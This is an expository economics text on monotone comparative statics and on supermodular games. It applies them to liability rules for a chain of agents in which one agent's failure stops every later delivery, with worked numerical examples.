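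An average over uncertain outcomes is a weighted sum, so it also preserves increasing differences if neither agent's spending changes the probabilities. If earlier spending changes them, the modeler needs a further condition. Let θ be the quality of the part, and suppose that the later agent's gain from spending more never falls as θ rises. If higher earlier spending makes θ at least as likely as before to exceed any given level, the later agent's expected gain from spending more rises or stays the same.

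Products need more care. If f and g are smooth functions of x₁ and x₂, the cross-derivative of their product is

f₁₂g + f₁g₂ + f₂g₁ + fg₁₂,

where subscripts stand for derivatives. All four terms are nonnegative if f and g are nonnegative, rise with both amounts, and have increasing differences. In the simplest case, one factor depends only on earlier spending and the other only on later spending. The cross-difference is then the change in one factor times the change in the other, so the two factors must move in the same direction, as Golden shows for payoffs on a grid.

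The later agent may also make a further choice that the modeler wants to remove from the problem. Suppose the assembler chooses machinery x₂ and training z, and its payoff u(x₁, x₂, z) has increasing differences in every pair of variables. Let v(x₁, x₂) be its payoff when it chooses the best amount of training. To show that v has increasing differences too, take x₁ < x₁′ and x₂ < x₂′. Let z be the best training at (x₁, x₂′) and w the best training at (x₁′, x₂). Then

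v(x₁, x₂′) + v(x₁′, x₂) = u(x₁, x₂′, z) + u(x₁′, x₂, w)
≤ u(x₁, x₂, min(z, w)) + u(x₁′, x₂′, max(z, w))
≤ v(x₁, x₂) + v(x₁′, x₂′).

The second line follows from increasing differences, and the third holds because v uses the best training at each point. The third line can fail if someone with a different objective chooses z, so folding back a game between agents can destroy complementarity.

The argument also requires that the assembler can choose machinery and training independently. Suppose machinery x₂ and training z share a budget, x₂ + z ≤ 1, and the assembler's payoff is x₁z + x₂. No cross-derivative is negative, but if the supplier raises x₁ from 0 to 2, the assembler moves its whole budget from machinery to training, and x₂ falls from 1 to 0.

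### Taking logarithms

A positive payoff is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular. For a later agent that chooses a single amount, the relevant requirement is that the ratio u₂(x₁, x₂′)/u₂(x₁, x₂) never fall as x₁ rises, for any x₂ < x₂′. The logarithm preserves the ranking of the agent's actions, so the same actions maximize u₂ and log u₂, and Topkis's result applies to log u₂.

Suppose the supplier's spending produces a more advanced kit, with n components to fit. The assembler promises its workers a share x of the sale price, and they fit each component correctly with probability x. The product sells for 1 if every component works and for nothing otherwise. The assembler's expected payoff is (1 − x)xⁿ, where 0 < x < 1.

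This payoff does not have increasing differences, since raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 0.07 with one component but by only 0.023 with two. Its logarithm, log(1 − x) + n log x, does have increasing differences, because raising x increases n log x by more when the number of components n is larger. The best share is x = n/(n + 1), which rises from one half to two thirds to three quarters as n goes from one to three.

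A race between firms to patent an invention is not supermodular in its original payoffs, so Milgrom and Roberts take logarithms of the payoffs. They do the same for price competition. If a firm charges p, has a constant unit cost c and sells D units, the logarithm of its profit is log(p − c) + log D. Only the second term involves rivals' prices, so prices are strategic complements if the firm's demand becomes less sensitive to its own price, in percentage terms, when rivals charge more.

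Taking logarithms requires a positive payoff, but the payoff of an agent that guards against losses is often negative. Adding a large enough constant K makes it positive without changing which action is best. The logarithm of u + K has increasing differences when (u + K)u₁₂ ≥ u₁u₂. This condition is weaker than increasing differences in u where earlier spending and the agent's own spending move the payoff in opposite directions, and stricter where they move it in the same direction.

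Logarithms should be taken only after payoffs are added or averaged, because an agent that maximizes its expected payoff also maximizes the logarithm of the average payoff, but not necessarily the average of the logarithms. Adding log-supermodular functions can also produce a function that is not log-supermodular. For example, x₁ and x₂ are each log-supermodular when both amounts are positive, but x₁ + x₂ is not. If each amount can be 1 or 3, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the ratio of the sum at x₂ = 3 to the sum at x₂ = 1 from 4/2 to 6/4.

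### Single crossing and the effect of a fixed cost

Increasing differences restricts the size of a gain, but a best response depends only on its sign. Consider a later agent that either invests or does not:

| Earlier spending | Gain from investing | Best response | Gain after a fixed cost of 2.5 | Best response after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
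| High | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The gain falls from 3 to 2, so increasing differences fails. But once investing is profitable, it remains profitable as earlier spending rises, so the best response rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. This property is called single crossing. For any increase in own spending, if the gain is nonnegative at one level of earlier spending, it is nonnegative at every higher level, and if it is positive at one level, it is positive at every higher level.

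Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that when an agent chooses a single amount, its best responses rise with earlier spending for every possible set of options if and only if single crossing holds. Sufficiency follows from almost the same argument as Topkis's result, because that argument uses only the signs of the gains. Single crossing is also necessary because, if it fails, there are two amounts for which the larger is better at low earlier spending and worse at high earlier spending. An agent offered only those two amounts switches to the smaller one as earlier spending rises.

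For actions with several components, Milgrom and Shannon replace supermodularity with quasisupermodularity, which requires that if raising some components increases the payoff when the others are low, it also does so when the others are higher. In *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) explain how this condition works together with single crossing. Under single crossing, higher earlier spending directly encourages the assembler to buy machinery and train its workers, and under quasisupermodularity, the extra machinery and training then reinforce each other.

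Single crossing, unlike increasing differences, is not always preserved when payoffs are added. In the last two columns of the table, a fixed cost of 2.5 removes the complementarity by making the best response rise and then fall, even though the cost does not depend on earlier spending. Whenever the gain from investing is smaller at a higher level of earlier spending than at a lower one, some fixed cost or subsidy makes the gain positive at the lower level and negative at the higher one, so the investor invests only at the lower level. For a yes-or-no investor, complementarity therefore holds under every fixed cost and subsidy only if the payoff has increasing differences.

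*Aggregating the single crossing property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010) gives the exact condition under which sums preserve single crossing. If two gains each satisfy single crossing, and one is negative and the other positive at some level of earlier spending, we can divide the size of the negative gain by the positive one. Every sum of the two gains with positive weights satisfies single crossing if and only if this ratio never rises with earlier spending. In the example, the ratio rises from 2.5/3 (0.83) at medium spending to 2.5/2 (1.25) at high spending, so the condition fails. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) restates the result for any finite number of gains and adds a requirement missing from the theorem as published in 2012, that each gain must satisfy single crossing on its own.

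The same problem arises when earlier spending changes the odds of each quality level. Suppose the assembler's gain from investing is now −1 if the part is bad, 3 if it is fair and 2 if it is good. If 70% of parts are bad and 30% are fair, the assembler gains 0.2 on average by investing. If the supplier turns all the fair parts into good ones, quality rises but the average gain falls to −0.1, so the assembler stops investing.

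A stronger condition on the probabilities rules this out. When earlier spending rises, the probability of each quality level must be multiplied by a factor that is larger for better quality. If the shares of bad, fair and good parts move from 70%, 30% and 0% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the condition holds and the average gain rises to 0.8. Quah and Strulovici use their theorem to derive the general result that a gain changing sign only once, from negative to positive, keeps that property after averaging with such probabilities. *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* examines how weaker assumptions about payoffs require stronger ones about probabilities.

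### Conditions weaker than single crossing

Single crossing is a condition on every pair of amounts, including pairs that an optimizing agent would never need to compare. Suppose an assembler sells its product for 1 and chooses its capacity, which costs 0.2 per unit. At first it can sell 4 units, and each costs 0.1 to make. After the supplier develops a better part, it can sell 6 units, but each costs 0.7 to make. In both cases, profit rises until capacity matches demand and then falls, so the best capacity rises from 4 to 6.

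Yet single crossing fails. A capacity of 10 earns more than a capacity of 2 with the old part (1.6 against 1.4) but less with the new part (−0.2 against 0.2). Neither capacity, however, is the best choice with either part.

Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, use an example of this kind to introduce a weaker condition, interval dominance. It applies the single crossing test to a pair of amounts only if, at the lower level of earlier spending, the larger amount is at least as good as every amount between them. The test doesn't apply to 2 and 10 because a capacity of 4 was better than 10. They proved that interval dominance makes best responses rise whenever the agent's options form an interval. Under a mild technical condition, best responses rise on every interval only if interval dominance holds.

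One way to prove interval dominance is to compare derivatives. Let f be the later agent's payoff when earlier spending is low, and g its payoff when earlier spending is high. Interval dominance holds if g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x) for some positive function α that never decreases. In the capacity example, α can be 1/7 up to a capacity of 6 and 1 beyond it.

The test works even when a payoff has many peaks. Suppose a later agent can leave a joint project at any date T. The cash flow u(t) may change sign many times, and the project collapses at a constant rate h, so the expected total return is the integral of e^(−ht)u(t) from 0 to T. If earlier spending cuts the collapse rate to k, the derivative of this return with respect to T is multiplied by e^((h−k)T). This factor is positive and rises with T, so the later agent stays at least as long. Quah and Strulovici prove this result for a fall in the discount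 rate, which enters the formula in the same way.

Interval dominance may not hold after costs are added either. If capacity costs 0.15 more per unit, the assembler still chooses 4 with the old part, but with the new one it loses money on every unit and chooses 0. Quah and Strulovici show that if α is at least 1 everywhere, the conclusion still holds after adding any cost that rises with the agent's own action. The project meets this condition, but the capacity example does not. According to Vives and Vravosinos, the main results about supermodular games extend to games that satisfy interval dominance.

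If an agent has several best responses, a modeler can also use a weaker definition of a rise in them. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, require only that for every old best response there is a new one at least as high, and for every new one there is an old one at least as low. A change from {0, 2} to {1, 3} meets this definition. It does not meet the one in Topkis's theorem, which would require 2 to remain a best response because 2 was an old best response and 1, which is lower, is a new one.

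Their conditions on payoffs reduce to single crossing and interval dominance when an agent chooses a single amount. They are more useful when an action has several parts. Suppose an assembler needs 5 units of safety work, split in any way between machinery and training, and needs 8 units after the supplier invests. Machinery and training are substitutes, so the payoff isn't supermodular, and there is no highest best response. But the assembler can move from any split of the 5 units to a split of the 8 without reducing either part.

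In a March 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, Che and colleagues relax the requirement that the available actions form a lattice. Suppose a vendor sells machinery and training only in the packages (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3). Both (2,1) and (1,2) contain everything in (1,0) and (0,1), but neither contains the other, so (1,0) and (0,1) have no least upper bound. The packages still form what Che and colleagues call a pseudo-lattice, in which two actions may have several minimal upper bounds and several maximal lower bounds. The paper extends Milgrom and Shannon's theorem and Tarski's theorem to pseudo-lattices.

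An important example is the set of random choices over actions with several parts, which is usually not a lattice. Che and colleagues show that quasisupermodularity can fail on this set even when the payoff from nonrandom actions is supermodular. They therefore use increasing differences and supermodularity, which averaging preserves, to prove that optimal random choices rise in the weaker sense.

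Che and colleagues also split single crossing into two conditions, which is useful when ties matter. If an increase in own spending that does not lower the payoff still does not lower it when earlier spending rises, the highest best response never falls. If an increase that strictly raises the payoff still does so when earlier spending rises, the lowest best response never falls. Some models satisfy only one condition. When two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, a firm whose rival charges less than the firm's cost can choose any higher price as a best response, because it sells nothing at any of them. If the rival raises its price above that cost, the firm wants to undercut it, so its highest best response falls, although its lowest never does.

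A modeler may only want to compare two situations, such as the assembler's choices before and after a new contract. Amir and Rietzke show that neither payoff then has to be quasisupermodular if a third payoff between them is. Suppose machinery and training reinforce each other in the assembler's basic profit. Under the old contract the assembler also pays a fee that rises with machinery, and under the new one it receives a subsidy that rises with training. Either the fee or the subsidy could make the payoff no longer quasisupermodular. But the basic profit lies between the two payoffs, because any increase in machinery and training that is profitable under the old contract is also profitable without either contract, and any that is profitable without either is also profitable under the new one. The assembler's best choices are therefore higher under the new contract.

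### Reversing one agent's order

If two agents' actions are strategic substitutes, reversing the sign of one action turns them into complements. Let y₂ = −x₂, so that a higher y₂ means less spending by the second agent. This reverses the sign of the cross-derivative in both agents' payoffs, so decreasing differences become increasing differences. All the results about supermodular games then apply, and the agents' behavior is unchanged.

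Those results need translating back into the original order. For example, the highest equilibrium in the new order is the one in which the first agent spends the most and the second spends the least. Milgrom and Roberts apply this to two firms that can drill for oil early or wait to learn from each other's wells. The equilibrium in which the first firm drills early most often is the best one for the second firm and the worst for the first.

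Reversing the order on some agents' actions does not turn substitutes into complements when there are three agents whose actions are all substitutes for one another. At least two of the agents will have their orders both reversed or both unchanged, so their actions remain substitutes. Suppose that three agents are arranged in a circle and each invests exactly when the previous one does not. If the first invests, the second does not, so the third does, and then the first should not. If the first does not invest, the same reasoning implies that it should. This game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium, whereas a supermodular game always has one.

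Reversal works for larger groups if the agents can be divided into two camps, with complements inside each camp and substitutes between them. For example, in a chain of substitutes where each agent responds only to the one immediately before it, reversing the order on every second agent's spending turns the substitutes into complements. But if the third agent also cuts its spending when the first spends more, no reversal works, because the third would have to be in the opposite camp from both the first and the second, who are already in opposite camps.

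## A chain in which one failure stops everyone after it

In the chain that Gudmundsson and colleagues study, an agent's spending is useful only if everyone before it succeeds. More spending by earlier agents therefore encourages later agents to spend more, whatever rule divides the losses from a failure. But the rule determines how much they spend, and under one simple rule they can spend so much that they would be better off spending nothing.

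### The model

There are n agents in a fixed order, and each has promised a delivery to the next. Agent n delivers to customers outside the model. If agent i fails to deliver, agent i + 1 loses ℓᵢ and cannot deliver either, so agent i + 2 loses ℓᵢ₊₁, and so on. A failure by agent i therefore causes total losses of ℓᵢ + … + ℓₙ.

All agents choose their spending at the same time, before knowing whether anyone will fail. If everyone before agent i succeeds, agent i succeeds with probability pᵢ(xᵢ). This probability is zero if the agent spends nothing, and it rises with spending at a diminishing rate. Its slope is infinite at zero, so an agent that would pay for its own failure and has some chance of receiving its delivery always benefits from spending at least a little.

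A liability rule sets what each agent pays after a failure. If agent i is the first to fail, agent j pays φ(i, j). An agent's direct liability, φ(i, i), is what it pays when it is the first to fail. Its indirect liability is what it pays when an earlier agent fails, even though it never had a chance to succeed. Agents that have already delivered pay nothing, and the payments add up to the total loss.

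One simple rule makes the first agent to fail, i, pay the total loss, so φ(i, i) = ℓᵢ + … + ℓₙ. Another makes each agent j pay ℓⱼ, the loss to its own customer, regardless of who failed first.

The model also fits damage that spreads in stages. Gudmundsson and colleagues give the example of an apartment fire, where the first task is to protect other buildings, the second to protect the rest of the building, and the third to put out the fire. If failure at these stages causes total damage of L₁, L₂ and L₃, respectively, then ℓ₁ = L₁ − L₂, ℓ₂ = L₂ − L₃ and ℓ₃ = L₃.

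In their 2024 preprint, Gudmundsson and colleagues prove their results for a single line of agents. They published the paper in *Management Science* in March 2026. According to a follow-up by two of them and two other researchers, *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026), the published version covers trees in which an agent can have several suppliers but only one customer.

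### Why earlier spending encourages later spending

Let Pₖ₋₁ = p₁(x₁) × … × pₖ₋₁(xₖ₋₁) be the probability that every agent before k succeeds. Agent k's expected cost is

Cₖ = (expected indirect liability) + Pₖ₋₁(1 − pₖ(xₖ))φ(k, k) + xₖ.

The first term depends only on earlier agents, so agent k cannot affect it. Spending a little more changes agent k's cost at the rate

∂Cₖ/∂xₖ = 1 − Pₖ₋₁ pₖ′(xₖ) φ(k, k).

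The extra spending costs 1 per unit and raises the agent's chance of success by pₖ′(xₖ). This saves the agent its direct liability, but only if everyone before it has succeeded. Differentiating again with respect to the spending of an earlier agent i gives

∂²Cₖ/∂xᵢ∂xₖ = −(Pₖ₋₁/pᵢ(xᵢ)) pᵢ′(xᵢ) pₖ′(xₖ) φ(k, k).

The cross-derivative of agent k's cost, Cₖ, with respect to its own spending and an earlier agent's spending is never positive. An agent's payoff is minus its cost, so the same cross-derivative of the payoff is never negative. The cross-derivative with a later agent's spending is zero, because later spending does not enter Cₖ. The game is therefore supermodular under every liability rule.

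As in the earlier machinery example, the assembler's reliability matters only if the supplier delivers, so a more reliable supplier gives the assembler more reason to spend on its own reliability. A liability rule can weaken this effect by reducing the assembler's direct liability, but cannot reverse it.

### Finding the only equilibrium

Agent 1's expected cost is (1 − p₁(x₁))φ(1, 1) + x₁, which depends only on its own spending. Because returns to spending diminish, a single amount minimizes this cost whatever the later agents do, so it strictly dominates all others. Given that amount, agent 2's cost depends only on its own spending, and again a single amount minimizes it. The same holds for each later agent in turn. After n steps only one outcome remains, so the game is dominance-solvable and has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

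This argument requires only one-way dependence and a single best response for each agent, so it holds for either sign of the cross-derivative, including when investments are substitutes. In one example from the previous section, the assembler spends (2 − q)²/4 when the supplier delivers a good part with probability q, so it spends less the more reliable the supplier is. If the supplier's payoff does not depend on the assembler, the supplier has one best amount and the assembler has one best response to it, so there is still only one equilibrium.

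Without one-way dependence, a supermodular game can have several equilibria. Suppose the supplier and the assembler each lose 3 million unless both succeed, and each succeeds with probability √x if it spends x million, up to 1 million. If one spends nothing, the other's spending is useless, so both spending nothing and losing 3 million each is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for both to spend 1 million and avoid the 3 million loss.

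In that example the supplier also loses when the assembler fails. Gudmundsson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents that have delivered pay nothing, so the one-way dependence comes from both the liability rule and the order in which parts move.

Two-way dependence is common when agents are not arranged in a sequence. In *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, Guttel and Leshem (2014) consider two manufacturers that each make one component of a product. A component is defective with probability ⅔, or ⅓ if its maker takes care, and consumers lose 90 if at least one component is defective. The manufacturers must compensate consumers in full, splitting the bill in proportion to their defect rates. If care costs 20, there are two equilibria in which neither manufacturer randomizes. Either both take care, at a total cost of 45 each, or neither does, at 40 each.

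### Seeing what earlier agents spent

Suppose that agents in the chain move in turn and see earlier spending. The supplier can use backward induction to predict how the assembler will respond, but its own payoff does not depend on the assembler's spending, so it spends the same amount as before. The assembler therefore does too. The same argument applies to any number of agents.

The assembler cannot change the outcome even with empty threats, because nothing it could threaten to do would hurt the supplier. Whether the assembler can see the supplier's spending matters only after the supplier makes a mistake. When the supplier spends too little, the assembler cuts its own spending only if it sees this. Visibility can change the outcome when earlier agents care about later spending, as in the next section.

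If agent k can see whether earlier agents succeeded, not just what they spent, and can wait until they all have, it chooses the amount at which pₖ′(xₖ)φ(k, k) = 1. Pₖ₋₁ no longer appears in this condition, so earlier spending does not affect how much agent k spends once its turn comes. The complementarity in the chain therefore depends on agents having to invest before they know whether their investment will be useful.

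*Successive Incentives* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) studies a process in which each agent invests only after the previous one has succeeded. Each success creates one unit of value, and a reward rule divides the total. An agent's reward can depend on later agents' successes, so the rule determines whether their spending encourages or discourages the earlier agent's investment. If every successful agent keeps the unit it creates, later spending does not affect its incentives. If later agents give part of their units to the agent that started the process, that agent gains more from succeeding when they spend more. Another rule gives a growing jackpot to the last agent to succeed. Each agent then benefits if the next one fails, so higher spending by the next agent reduces its gain from investing.

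### When investing is worse than doing nothing

Suppose a chain has two agents, a supplier and an assembler, and all amounts are in millions. If the supplier fails, the assembler loses 0.4. If the assembler does not deliver, its customers lose 1. An agent that spends x, where x is at most 1, succeeds with probability √x.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the two success probabilities, so the agents spend s₁² and s₂². Let d be the supplier's direct liability. The assembler's direct liability is 1 under any rule, because its failure causes only the loss to customers and no one else can be liable for it. The supplier minimizes d(1 − s₁) + s₁², so s₁ = d/2. The assembler minimizes s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂², so s₂ = s₁/2 = d/4. The total cost of losses and precautions is

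0.4(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₁s₂) + s₁² + s₂² = 1.4 − 0.2d + 3d²/16.

The liability rule affects this total only through d:

| If the supplier fails first | Supplier's direct liability | Supplier spends | Assembler spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler pays everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Each agent pays for its own customer's loss | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
| Supplier pays the efficient amount | 0.533 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 1.347 |
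| Supplier pays everything | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.1225 | 1.4875 |

If the first agent to fail pays for everything, the total cost is 1.4875, more than the 1.4 the agents would lose if they spent nothing. The same is true for any d above about 1.07. The supplier spends too much because it would have to pay for the customers' loss of 1, even though the assembler would probably have caused that loss anyway.

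Because the investments are complements, the supplier's excess spending leads the assembler to spend more too. The assembler spends about seven times the efficient amount, but this is the right response to a supplier that spends 0.49. If the assembler had spent only 0.018, the total cost would have been even higher, at 1.534. The waste comes from the supplier's liability, not from the assembler's response.

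Guttel and Leshem's manufacturers can also take too much care. If care costs 16 instead of 20, each manufacturer takes care whatever the other does, and they pay 82 in total, compared with 80 if neither took care. When one manufacturer is careless, the other's care reduces expected harm by 10 but its own liability by 16⅔, because part of the bill shifts to the careless one. If consumers are harmed only when both components are defective, one manufacturer's care makes the other's less useful, and Guttel and Leshem find that manufacturers take too little care.

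Guttel, Procaccia and Winter (2021), in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, found that when several parties can be liable for a single harm, every rule for dividing the liability carries a risk of excessive care. In the chain, a suitable rule can prevent excessive care. One difference is that the chain has an order, so a rule can charge the first agent to fail for exactly the harm its failure adds.

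### The efficient direct liability

Spending is efficient if it minimizes total cost, which includes everyone's expected losses and precautions. The first theorem of Gudmundsson and colleagues gives the direct liabilities that make agents choose it. When agent i spends a little more, total cost changes at the rate

1 − Pᵢ₋₁ pᵢ′(xᵢ) [ℓᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ℓᵢ₊₁ + pᵢ₊₁pᵢ₊₂ℓᵢ₊₂ + …],

where each probability depends on that agent's spending. The agent's own cost changes at the rate 1 − Pᵢ₋₁ pᵢ′(xᵢ) φ(i, i). At efficient spending x*, total cost is at its minimum, so the first rate is zero. For the agent to choose x*, the second must be zero too, so φ(i, i) must equal the expression in brackets at x*:

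φ(i, i) = ℓᵢ + Σₖ₍ₖ>ᵢ₎ pᵢ₊₁(xᵢ₊₁*) × … × pₖ(xₖ*) ℓₖ.

The condition is also sufficient, because each agent's cost is convex in its own spending.

Under the formula, an agent pays for the loss to its own customer, plus each later loss multiplied by the probability that the agents in between would have prevented it. In the two-agent example, an efficient assembler succeeds with probability 0.133, so the supplier should pay 0.4 + 0.133 × 1 = 0.533. Gudmundsson and colleagues compare this with the Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which charge each participant for the harm it imposes on others.

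The supplier's failure causes a total loss of 1.4, so the assembler must pay the remaining 0.867. In general, later agents must pay something whenever they might have failed anyway.

The efficient rule moves much of the cost to the assembler. If the first to fail pays everything, the supplier's expected cost is 0.910 and the assembler's is 0.578. Under the efficient rule, they are 0.462 and 0.884. The assembler would therefore object to the change unless the supplier compensated it. If the supplier pays the assembler 0.4 whether or not anything fails, both are better off than when the first to fail pays everything, and the payment does not affect how much either spends on precautions.

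There can be more than one efficient list of investments even when each pᵢ is strictly concave, because total cost contains products of the success probabilities. The preprint incorrectly states that strict concavity guarantees exactly one. Suppose that the assembler instead succeeds with probability x₂/0.45, so spending 0.45 makes success certain. The supplier can then spend 0.04 and the assembler nothing, or they can spend 0.49 and 0.45 respectively. Both outcomes are efficient, with a total cost of 1.36. The assembler's technology here is linear, but bending it slightly makes it strictly concave, and adjusting its price restores the tie. The formula for direct liability still works, but the agents first have to pick which efficient outcome they want. The supplier's direct liability is 0.4 for the first and 1.4 for the second.

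If all agents have the same technology, efficient spending falls along the chain, because a later agent is less likely to get a chance to succeed and its success prevents fewer losses. Complementarity makes later agents respond to earlier spending, but it does not make them spend more than earlier agents. Gudmundsson and colleagues simulated 10,000 chains of eight agents with random losses between 1 and 100. Expected costs fell only slightly along the chain, mainly because later agents spent less on precautions.

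### Dividing the indirect liability

With three or more agents, efficiency does not determine how later agents should share the indirect liability. Gudmundsson and colleagues narrow the choice with two requirements. First, an agent should not pay more when someone earlier fails than when it is the first to fail. Second, its indirect liability should not depend on which earlier agent failed.

Under these requirements, agent j's indirect liability is a fraction 1 − πⱼ of its direct liability, where πⱼ is between 0 and 1. The direct liabilities follow from this. If agent i fails instead of agent i + 1, the total loss is higher by ℓᵢ, while everyone after agent i + 1 pays the same in both cases. So φ(i, i) + φ(i, i + 1) = ℓᵢ + φ(i + 1, i + 1), and therefore

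φ(i, i) = ℓᵢ + πᵢ₊₁ φ(i + 1, i + 1).

If every πⱼ is 1, the first agent to fail pays for everything, and if every πⱼ is 0, each agent pays for its own customer's loss. Gudmundsson and colleagues recommend a rule, φ*, that sets πⱼ to agent j's efficient success probability, pⱼ(xⱼ*). Two indices in the preprint's formal definition of φ* are wrong, but its proofs use the version described here.

Suppose that three agents can cause losses of 10, 20 and 100, and that the efficient success probabilities of agents 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.9. Starting from the end of the chain, the direct liabilities are 100 for agent 3, 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 for agent 2, and 10 + 0.8 × 110 = 98 for agent 1. The full rule is:

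| First to fail | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 98 | 22 | 10 | 130 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, agents 2 and 3 pay 32 between them. Other efficient rules could split that amount differently, which would change who bears the cost but not how much anyone spends.

The second theorem gives another reason to choose φ*. It is the only rule under which, at efficient spending, a small change in one agent's spending has no first-order effect on any agent's expected cost. In the two-agent example, the assembler pays 0.867 if the supplier fails. If the supplier succeeds, the assembler fails with probability 0.867 and then pays 1, so its expected payment is also 0.867. If the assembler spends the efficient amount, its expected cost is therefore 0.884 whatever the supplier does.

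Under φ*, a later agent that keeps its own spending fixed is indifferent to earlier spending, and one that can adjust its spending prefers the others to depart from efficiency. Gudmundsson and colleagues instead describe φ* as creating a game in which each agent wants the others to spend efficiently. In the example, an assembler that responds optimally has its highest expected cost, 0.884, when the supplier spends the efficient amount. Its expected cost is 0.867 if the supplier is sure to fail and 0.75 if the supplier is sure to succeed. The efficient outcome is still the only equilibrium because the assembler does not control the supplier's spending.

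### How large the waste can be

In the two-agent example, making the first agent to fail pay everything raises total cost by about 10% over the efficient level. The third theorem is that the ratio of total cost to the efficient level has no upper limit across all chains.

To prove it, Gudmundsson and colleagues consider a chain in which the last loss is 1 and every other loss is a tiny amount ε. Preventing the last loss requires all n agents to succeed. Whoever fails first must pay at least 1, so each agent is willing to spend almost 1 to avoid failing. The example uses a technology for which each agent spends more than 1 − ε, even after allowing for the small chance that someone earlier fails. The agents therefore spend almost n in total to prevent losses of little more than 1. With ten agents and ε = 0.01, they spend more than 9.9, while spending nothing would cost them 1.09 in losses.

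This is a worst case with a technology chosen to produce it, so it does not indicate how much waste is typical. Gudmundsson and colleagues note that waste can also be unlimited under the opposite rule, where each agent pays only for its own customer's loss, because agents can then spend too little. If the customers' loss in the two-agent example rises from 1 to 100, it is efficient for each agent to spend 1 and succeed for certain, at a total cost of 2. But a supplier that is liable only for the assembler's loss of 0.4 still spends 0.04 and fails 80% of the time, so the total cost is about 81. In this example, making the first agent to fail pay for all losses leads to the efficient outcome.

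A third option is for each agent to pay a fixed share of the total loss, no matter who fails. The 2026 follow-up by Gudmundsson and colleagues recommends this for a different problem. In that model, a firm hit by a shock must cancel one of its contracts, the affected partner must cancel one of its own, and so on until the cancellations reach a final customer. The firm's choice of contract has no direct cost to it, so if it pays a fixed share of the total loss, it wants that total to be as small as possible. In a simulated network of 90 firms and 20 final customers, total losses were about 50% higher when each firm paid only for the loss it directly caused.

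Fixed shares work less well for precautions, because an agent pays for all of its own spending but receives only part of the benefit. If the supplier and the assembler in the original example each pay half of all losses, the supplier spends only 0.011 and the assembler only 0.0007, and the total cost is 1.367. This rule also removes one-way dependence, because the supplier now pays when the assembler fails.

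### Relaxing the assumptions

The efficient rule requires someone to know every loss and technology. Small errors may not matter much. In the two-agent example, setting the assembler's π to 0.3 instead of 0.133 raises total cost only from 1.347 to 1.352. But if π were above two thirds, the agents would be better off spending nothing.

Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest using observed failure rates as a practical substitute. These rates depend on the liability rule already in force, so one round of adjustment is not enough. If the first to fail pays everything, the assembler succeeds with probability 0.35. Setting π to 0.35 reduces that probability to 0.188, setting π to 0.188 reduces it to 0.147, and further rounds bring it to the efficient 0.133. This assumes the assembler does not anticipate the adjustments. If it did, it would have an extra reason to spend more, because a better record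 would reduce its indirect liability.

In *Sharing Sequentially Triggered Losses*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko (2024) argue that an agent who knows only its immediate partners should share the later losses from its failure with the agents after it, because it may not know the full consequences of failing. Their rules use fixed fractions that do not depend on anyone's technology.

Agent k can choose its spending without knowing each earlier agent's technology if it knows Pₖ₋₁, but that probability depends on every agent before it. Less information can be enough in other models. *Information Dependency in Mitigating Disruption Cascades* (Bakshi and Mohan, 2024) studies tree-shaped supply networks in which a shock damages a firm and then interrupts its customers. If shocks do not hit several firms at once, a firm's equilibrium spending depends only on a neighborhood that reaches back to its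 suppliers' suppliers.

The model also assumes that agents are risk-neutral, but earlier spending encourages later spending whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose agent k is considering spending more. The extra spending is wasted if an earlier agent i fails, so if it is worthwhile overall, it must be worthwhile when agent i succeeds. Making agent i more likely to succeed then makes it more worthwhile. This is single crossing, so agent k's best responses still rise. Increasing differences can fail if agent k is risk-averse, because a more reliable agent i also makes agent k more likely to face a large bill of its own, which is when it most needs the money it has already spent. A risk-averse agent may also have several best responses, so the equilibrium may no longer be unique.

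Risk aversion changes which liability rule is best because it makes it matter who bears the risk. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, studies accidents in which people are risk-averse and private insurance often carries a markup of 30% to 40%. When injurers are liable regardless of fault, victims' limited access to affordable insurance justifies higher damages. A rule for a chain of risk-averse firms would also have to balance incentives against insurance, a tradeoff that the formula for efficient direct liability leaves out.

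The assumption that one failure stops everyone is more important for complementarity. Suppose that the assembler can sometimes rescue the order after the supplier fails, and that its spending makes a rescue more likely. If a rescue saves the assembler S and succeeds with probability r(x₂), its marginal benefit from spending is

P₁p₂′(x₂)φ(2, 2) + (1 − P₁)r′(x₂)S.

The assembler's marginal return on spending rises with the supplier's reliability P₁ only if p₂′(x₂)φ(2, 2) is greater than r′(x₂)S. If the assembler's spending is more useful for rescuing orders than for completing normal ones, the supplier's spending becomes a substitute for it.

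Effort after a failure can also reverse conclusions about overinvestment. Kim and Tomlin (2013), in *Guilt by Association*, study a system that goes down if any of its parts fails, where a different firm restores each part. If firms can invest only in recovery capacity, they invest too much, and the system is available more of the time than is efficient. If they can also invest in prevention, they spend too little on it and too much on recovery, and the system is available less of the time than is efficient.

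## When later investors see what earlier ones spent

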